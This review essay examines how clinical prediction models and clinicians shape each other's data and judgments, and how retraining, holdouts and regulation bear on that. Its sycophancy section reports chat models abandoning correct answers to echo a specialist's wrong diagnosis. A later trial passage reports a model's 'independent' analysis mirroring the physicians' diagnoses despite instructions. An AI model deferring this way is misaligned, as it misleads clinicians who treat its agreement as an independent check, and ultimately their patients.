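Such a model can also pass the usual tests of accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. It decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest, which are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting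 from it.

The left-hand column below gives invented numbers for that example. The right-hand column shows the opposite case, in which doctors give a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Each example has two groups of 100 patients, and care changes for only one group.

| | Radiotherapy withdrawn | Preventive drug given |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted event | Surviving six months | Heart attack |
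| Rate in the group with unchanged care | 60% | 10% |
| Rate in the other group before the model | 40% | 40% |
| Rate in the other group with the model in use | 20% | 20% |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Result | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer heart attacks |

Withdrawing radiotherapy pushes the two groups' survival rates further apart, so the model separates them better. The drug brings the groups closer together, which makes the model look worse. If the drug worked so well that both groups had a 10% risk, the AUC would fall to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

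van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be harmful and keep or improve its AUC under quite ordinary conditions. Their proof covers a simple setting, in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. In numerical experiments, some harmful models improved their AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

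Checking calibration is more likely to reveal a problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive six months, but only 20% did. The researchers prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it hasn't changed outcomes for any patient group. A gap between predicted and observed rates is therefore a sign that something has changed, for better or worse. Retraining would remove that sign, because the new model would correctly predict 20% survival, and the center would go on withholding radiotherapy.

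No one seems to have measured how often predictions fulfil themselves in this way on real wards. The evidence consists of proofs and hypothetical cases, which depend on doctors reserving treatment for patients they expect to do well. Doctors do this in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of small cell lung cancer, where doctors use scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

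### Success that looks like failure

In the drug example, a hospital may also abandon a good model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated what happens when clinicians treat patients flagged by a published model. The model appeared less accurate as clinicians treated more of the flagged patients and as the treatment worked better, although its predictions had not changed.

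This doesn't explain every poor result. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that the Epic Sepsis Model, used in hundreds of US hospitals, had an AUC of 0.63 when researchers tested it at a large academic center, and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment may change how we should interpret findings like this one. In principle it could, because when an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the patient no longer counts as a case the model caught. But for a model that missed only one-third of cases to appear to miss two-thirds, its alerts would have had to prevent three-quarters of the cases it caught, which seems unlikely.

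Retraining a model after successful treatment can also make it underestimate risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "naive updating" for fitting a new model to patients' initial data and final outcomes while ignoring what doctors did in between because of the old model. One of its examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors respond to the old model's scores by taking patients off the drug. The new model then underestimates the drug's danger because many patients initially recorded as taking it stopped in time.

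Suppose the risk is 30% for patients who stay on the drug and 10% for those who stop. Suppose also that doctors stop the drug for 80% of patients when the score shows a risk of 30% and for 20% when it shows 14%, with the share rising linearly between those scores.

| Version of the score | Risk shown | Patients taken off the drug | Risk in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 14% |
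| 2 | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 65% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 31% | 24% |

The score eventually settles at about 21%, and doctors then stop the drug for 46% of patients. If the hospital had kept the first version, doctors would have kept stopping it for 80%, and the average risk would have stayed at 14%. Each new version fitted its data perfectly, but updating the score left patients worse off.

Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores always lead to more intervention, and intervention always lowers risk, repeated naive updating either settles on one value or eventually alternates between two. They also show that a better fitting method can make the model perform worse over successive updates. Their theory assumes that each version is trained only on the latest batch of patients, so a system that kept older records would behave differently.

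### How large the effect is

Simulations differ on how much a model worsens when it is retrained after successful treatment. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and 5% of its correct warnings enabled doctors to save the patient. After one round of retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when warnings had no effect. Its false alarm rate was 73%, compared with 56%. Performance largely stabilized after one or two rounds.

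This drop is surprisingly large. The model was set to catch 90% of deaths, so saving 5% of those patients prevents fewer than one death in twenty. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk, which may explain some of the drop.

The same study found that one model can contaminate another's training data. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so a successful kidney model changes the records that a later mortality model learns from. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented an injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the mortality model's training data disappeared. The mortality model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but a measure more sensitive to false alarms fell from 0.23 to 0.16. A hospital could therefore have this problem even with a model it had never used or updated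 before.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from a Toronto hospital that has used a warning system called CHARTwatch on its medical wards since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The researchers used these findings to choose realistic settings for a simulation of retraining. The setting closest to what they had observed was one in which 10% of correct warnings prevented a bad outcome.

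With realistic settings, contamination changed the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining. This was far less than in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, although fewer of the warnings in that simulation had been effective. The two studies used different patients and models, so it isn't clear which result is more typical, but the CHARTwatch study has the advantage of starting from a live ward. Colacci and colleagues also found that the effects add up over time, so a small loss at each retraining may be tolerable for a model that engineers retrain every two years but much less so for one that updates every week.

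### Doctors who learn the model's mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, is the best-documented part of the loop. Challen and colleagues write that it is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. They add that people are least likely to notice a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift, all of which are common on a ward.

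Experiments have found that wrong advice misleads specialists as well as beginners. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites two of them. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a radiologist, so some apparent trust in machines may be trust in advice generally. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists AI ratings of mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists were considerably less accurate than this group when the AI was wrong.

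Training doctors to use AI may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who got only correct advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the cases scored 73%. These experiments used test cases, and a doctor with a real patient has other sources of information and stronger reasons to check the advice.

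People can also keep making a model's errors after they stop receiving its advice. In 2023 Vicente and Matute asked volunteers to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Some of them had help from a supposed AI that always made the same kind of mistake. When the help stopped, they went on making that mistake more often than people who had never had it. The task was artificial and the volunteers had no medical knowledge, so doctors might resist better. But if a hospital switches its model off for a week to collect independent labels, those labels may still contain some of the model's errors, because the doctors may have picked them up.

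The 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues covered real patients at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It included only colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

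If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors missed them in about 60 more patients per thousand in the second. A model that then learned from the doctors' unaided reports would treat those patients as healthy. But the study was observational and had no comparison centers without AI. The patients or the workload may have changed at the same time, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline lasts.

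Working with a machine can also improve skill. In Cha's experiment with chest X-rays, doctors who studied correctly labeled images from a classifier's training data became more accurate, and so did the classifiers they trained. The effect on skill may depend on whether people practice making the judgment themselves or only check one already made.

### Models that defer to doctors

Conversely, chat models can adopt the doctor's mistake. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chat models on 200 diagnostic cases in March 2026. Each model answered three versions of the question for each case, in separate sessions. One was neutral, one added that the finding was "thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributed that wrong diagnosis to a specialist.

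| Version of the question | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.8% | 89.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis suggested | 47.8% | 78.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis from a specialist | 35.5% | 76.7% |

When the wrong diagnosis was attributed to the specialist, the models switched to it in 43% of cases on average. Their stated confidence didn't help identify the errors, because in that version it was about the same for right and wrong answers. Some models that would have been wrong anyway also changed their answer to match the specialist's. This didn't lower their accuracy, but it removed a disagreement that might have prompted someone to look at the case again.

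Moving toward a specialist's opinion is often sensible, but the study used only wrong opinions, so it can't show whether deference would help or hurt across a normal mix of cases. The models also ran without their extended reasoning modes, and newer models may behave differently. The paper cites one study that found such deference in 7% of responses and another, using different methods, that found it in 58%.

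Deference does, however, make a model's agreement much less informative. Suppose a doctor who is 60% sure of her diagnosis consults a model that agrees with correct diagnoses 90% of the time. If the model agreed with wrong diagnoses only 10% of the time, its agreement would justify raising her confidence to 93%. If deference raises that 10% to 43%, her confidence should rise only to 76%. A doctor who treats the model's agreement as an independent second opinion will therefore be far too confident, because it partly reflects her own opinion.

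The radiology paper also suggests that such an answer could in turn mislead the doctor. This inference combines the paper's own results with experiments on physicians by Gaube, Dratsch and their colleagues. The radiology study did not observe doctors using the models to reach a diagnosis, so it does not show how often they would have noticed the mistake.

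## Keeping the loop tied to what happens to patients

If a hospital stopped clinicians and a model from influencing each other, it would lose what each might learn from the other. But it can make sure that some of the training data comes from outside this loop. In the earlier example, giving verified outcomes a weight of only 10% eventually brought both sides' estimates to the true risk. The remedies below are ways to get such data or to limit the damage when it is scarce.

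| Failure | Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians repeat the model's estimate | Record their judgment first | Time, and perhaps less use of good advice | Experiments on test cases |
| Labels contain the model's errors | Store what the clinician had seen, and check a random sample | Reviewers' time | Statistical theory |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Withhold some scores, or model the effect of treatment | Some patients go without a useful score, or the model rests on untestable assumptions | Theorems and simulations |
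| An update makes the model worse | Limit how much updates can lose on average | Slower adaptation | Theorems, simulations and old records |
| Clinicians' picture of the model goes out of date | Make updates that preserve what the old model got right | Some accuracy | Old records |

Nobody seems to have tested these remedies together in a working loop.

### Recording the clinician's judgment first

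If the doctor enters her estimate before she sees the model's estimate of 43%, she can't be copying it. The model can learn from her first estimate, while the patient gets the treatment the doctor chooses after seeing both estimates.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The AI flagged any finding with a confidence of at least 60%. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, crossing that threshold raised the chance of reporting a finding by 24 percentage points, compared with 11 in the other group. Some of the 11 points may reflect the images rather than the flags, because radiologists in that group rarely changed their provisional diagnoses.

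Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who recorded a diagnosis first. On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, the immediate group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Recording a diagnosis first took no more time. These are small differences from a small study, but they matter for training data, and the company was already using the AI to help radiologists label new images.

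One worry is that doctors who commit to an answer first will then ignore good advice. The veterinary radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements. The quality of the advice may explain part of the gap. Only about half of the AI's flags on the dog X-rays were correct, while 96% of the ear diagnoses that clinicians switched to were correct. The first answers in the ear study also show that, after seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

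Physicians may do worse if they answer before consulting an AI than if they consult it from the start. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI, while those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the physicians who consulted it from the start did better by about 9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps.

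The trial also showed that the model's judgment needs the same protection as the doctor's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The researchers made this comparison after noticing the pattern, and it covered only 58 cases, but it would still be safer for the software to save the model's answer before giving it the doctor's.

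Doctors should also state their confidence before seeing the model's answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians working on ophthalmology cases became more confident after using a chatbot, even when it had changed their answer from right to wrong.

Many warning systems raise no alert for most patients. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians may take the lack of an alert as reassurance, and that a rule requiring them to judge first gives no protection if it applies only when the system raises an alert. Their argument is conceptual and they have not tested it. A hospital could address this problem by also asking for judgments on a random sample of patients without alerts, but busy staff would have more forms to fill in.

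### Storing what the clinician had seen

For the remaining cases, the record should show which version of the model was running, what score it displayed, and whether the clinician had opened the score before answering. Recording this takes little effort, and an update rule can then compare her answer with the score she saw instead of treating the answer as independent evidence.

Without this information, a large dataset can be hard to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the list, the review treats this figure as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy. A thousand diagnoses made without the list would have been better evidence of the AI's accuracy than the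 hundred thousand made with it, though clinicians could still have repeated errors they had learned from the AI earlier.

### Checking a random sample

Reviewers who see neither the score nor the treating doctor's diagnosis can check some cases, or staff can follow patients until their condition becomes clear. Reviewing only disagreements, as the bone marrow project did, misses errors that the doctor and model share. If both are wrong in 5% of the cases on which they agree, a random sample of 100 such cases will almost certainly include at least one error. If both are wrong in 1%, there is a 37% chance that the sample will include none.

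A hospital can still review disagreements more often than agreements if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that doctor and model agree on 900 patients and disagree on 100. Reviewers check 90 of the agreements and find that the model was wrong in 5, then check all 100 disagreements and find that it was wrong in 30. Because they checked only one in ten agreements, each error found there counts as ten, so the model was wrong about roughly 80 of the 1,000 patients, or 8%. Dividing the 35 errors by the 190 reviews without this correction would give 18%.

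The reviewers also have to be able to judge the cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators reached a kappa of 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel that labeled the dog X-rays for Fogliato and colleagues reached only 0.44, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. When experts agree this poorly, their majority vote is a weak substitute for a biopsy or a later scan.

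### Withholding the score from some patients

Reviewers can't tell from the record what would have happened to a patient if the score had not prompted treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from a randomly chosen group of patients, who get the best care available without it. Engineers then train the next version on this group alone. Patients whose doctors saw a score and decided not to treat can't replace this group, because the doctors had reasons for not treating them.

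With a holdout, the hospital denies some patients a tool it believes to be useful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives can be worse, because a holdout limits the harm to a few patients while a biased score harms everyone whose care it guides.

The earlier example of the drug that raises the risk of emergency admission shows how this can work. Repeated retraining made the score settle at about 21%, and doctors then stopped the drug for only 46% of patients. Suppose that without a score they would stop it for nobody:

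| Policy for 1,000 patients | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|
| Retrain on everyone | About 209 |
| Withhold the score from 100 and retrain on them | 30 + 126 = 156 |

The holdout prevents about 53 admissions overall. But 30 of the 100 patients without a score are admitted, compared with 14 if they had received the accurate score.

With 100 patients in the group, the estimated risk could easily be off by 5 points, and a score of 25% would lead doctors to stop the drug for only 61% of patients instead of 80%. A larger group makes the score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a holdout group of a well-chosen size keeps the total loss to about N^(2/3) for N patients. A population eight times as large then has four times the total loss, or half as much per patient. If a score has a lasting bias, the loss per patient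 doesn't shrink in this way.

The motivating case is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. The proposal is to give some women no score at their first scan and treat them according to ordinary good practice.

The reply to the objection is about total outcomes across patients, but a patient in the holdout could reasonably say that she bears a risk for other people's benefit. A hospital would have trouble answering her if the tool were known to save lives, as the CONCERN trial suggests its warning icon does. The case for a holdout is stronger when the benefit is small or uncertain, and comparing the holdout with other patients then also shows whether the score is still helping.

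### Estimating what treatment changed

Causal modeling is meant to provide the same information without withholding anything. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts prompt earlier antibiotics, which biases ordinary measures of its accuracy.

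One common method uses untreated patients to represent similar treated ones. If doctors give early treatment to 70% of patients with a certain record, each of the other 30% counts as about 3.3 patients. This works only if the record contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.

A doctor's private information breaks that assumption. Suppose 43% of patients with a certain record will deteriorate without intensive care, and the doctor transfers everyone who looks gray at the bedside. With the earlier figures, only 36% of those left on the ward will deteriorate. A causal model with no data on how patients look will therefore estimate the untreated risk at 36%, which is 7 points too low. The better the doctor is at noticing what the record lacks, the worse this problem can become. Recording her reasons would help, and so would partly randomizing which patients get a score.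 *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) also stresses that the assumptions a hospital has to make depend on whether it uses observational or experimental data.

### Updates that can't do much worse than no update

Even good outcome data can produce a bad update if engineers have too little of it. Testing each new version helps, but over a long series of tests, a bad update will eventually pass by luck. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 93% chance that at least one will pass in a year of weekly useless updates.

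Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, offer a guarantee that covers the whole series instead. They leave the original model in place and learn a correction to its score:

new probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × original score)))

Raising *a* raises every patient's predicted risk, and *b* controls how far apart high and low predicted risks are. The method starts with a probability distribution for *a* and *b* centered on the released version's values and updates it after each outcome. If the starting distribution is narrow, the correction changes slowly.

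The researchers measure two kinds of regret. Type I regret is how much worse the updated model does on average than the original would have done if nobody had touched it. Type II regret is how much worse it does than the best series of corrections chosen in hindsight. Updating too eagerly tends to raise Type I regret, and updating too slowly raises Type II. For the simplest version, the limit on Type I regret is of the order

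(d / T) × log(1 + T / d)

where *d* is the number of adjustable values and *T* the number of patients. With two values, going from 500 patients to 5,000 lowers the limit about sevenfold. It holds however the patients change, and developers can choose the starting distribution to keep the possible loss below a set margin.

Feng and colleagues replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, predicting which patients would receive a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). On a calibration index where 0 is ideal, the fixed model scored 1.53, the simplest correction scored 0.69, and a variant designed for conditions that keep changing scored 0.45. When the correction also used a second model that the researchers kept refitting, the AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.925.

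The guarantee applies to the average over time, so an updated model can still do worse than the original for a while, or for a particular group of patients. It also applies to recorded outcomes, which here were diagnoses. The correction gradually lowered the estimates as COPD diagnoses became less common. If diagnoses had fallen because doctors were missing more cases, the model would have learned to miss them too, without violating the guarantee. Feng and colleagues state that their method needs accurate outcomes, and suggest waiting until later visits have corrected missed diagnoses, or withholding predictions for some patients.

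### When a better model leads to worse decisions

An update can improve a model and still harm patients, because clinicians have learned when to trust the old version. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have kidney failure. The old model is wrong about all 20 and right about everyone else. The doctor knows this, so she ignores the model for patients with kidney failure and gets 18 of them right herself. The new model is right about all 20 but wrong about 10 of the others. If she keeps ignoring it for kidney failure and trusting it for everyone else, the number of patients judged correctly falls from 98 to 88, even though the model's own accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%.

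| | Old model | New model, doctor's habits unchanged | New model, doctor has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 correct | 90 correct | 90 correct |
| Doctor with model | 98 correct | 88 correct | 99 correct |

Until she adjusts, she keeps overruling the model where it is now right and accepting its 10 new mistakes. If those 10 diagnoses become training labels, the next version will learn the mistakes as correct answers.

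Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why a new version of a model gives a different answer for the same input. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models, which then recovered as people adjusted. Developers could describe each change in a short notice, but Hatherley points out that this becomes impractical for a system that changes every other day. A model that learns from every case would be even harder to keep up with.

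Another approach is to preserve what the old model got right. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) measure this using pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. In their illustration, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly. The new model ranks 28 correctly but gets one of the original 26 wrong, so compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

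Improving a model's accuracy does not guarantee high compatibility. If an update raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, compatibility could in principle be as low as 81%. Ötles and colleagues therefore added compatibility to the training objective. On intensive care data, this raised compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, while the AUC fell by 0.009, a drop that could be due to chance. They did not test whether clinicians noticed the difference or made better decisions.

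Compatibility also doesn't protect every patient. Siddappa and colleagues found that adding laboratory results pushed untested patients down the alert list, and they tried to prevent this by training for compatibility. The list then caught 11.3% of admitted patients without results, up from 4.2% but below the 18.8% it caught under ordinary retraining. Keeping these patients in exactly their old order raised the figure only to 7.3%, because tested patients still moved ahead of them.

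Using separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients worked much better. It brought the figure back to 18.7%, while the share of all admitted patients caught fell only from 38.4% to 38.1%. Results at a second hospital were similar. Someone still has to decide what share of the alerts untested patients should get. At the first hospital, the model also caught a slightly smaller share of untested Black patients with separate thresholds than with ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%).

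### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets manufacturers change a device without a new application if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized. In its guidance for AI devices, the agency recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

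Such a plan can stop an update that fails its tests, but its value for a learning loop depends on the test labels. If doctors saw the previous version's predictions when they made the test diagnoses, an update that had inherited that version's errors could pass. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that if updates don't need fresh approval, biases caused by the updating itself could go unnoticed.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a holdout, an audit or judgment-first labeling could each help meet the requirement. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment don't count as substantial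 modifications, which resembles the American approach.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. CMS lists medical devices among those products. Industry groups had asked for medical devices to follow only their own sector's rules, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final text kept them under both sets. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

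### Teaching a model and overseeing it

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) accepts that interactive learning is a loop, but points out that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". Yet people often describe a system that learns from corrections as having a "human in the loop", which suggests that someone is supervising it.

A doctor's correction is a piece of training data, and it may change the model very little. Suppose the model gives a patient a 5% risk and the doctor corrects it to 90%. Under the simple update rule with α at 0.01, the model then gives the next similar patient a 5.85% risk. The doctor may have protected her own patient, but the model is still almost as dangerous for the next one, so overseeing it requires someone who can switch it off or restore an earlier version.

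Teaching the model also makes the doctor a weaker check on it. Suppose she misses 10% of blood clots. If a model trained on verified outcomes also misses 10%, and its misses are unrelated to hers, she will catch nine in ten of the clots it misses. If the model has instead learned from her diagnoses and misses exactly the clots she does, she will catch none of them. She would also overrule this model less often, which could make it look safer.

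The clinician who trains the model is still useful as a check on individual patients, because what she notices at the bedside is new each time and may be information the model never had. But she will have trouble finding errors that come from her own way of judging. Finding those requires reviewers whose opinions stay out of the training data and who have the authority to stop the model. In a small hospital, every specialist in a field may have helped train the model, so the reviewers would have to come from elsewhere, and even they may share some of the hospital specialists' mistakes.
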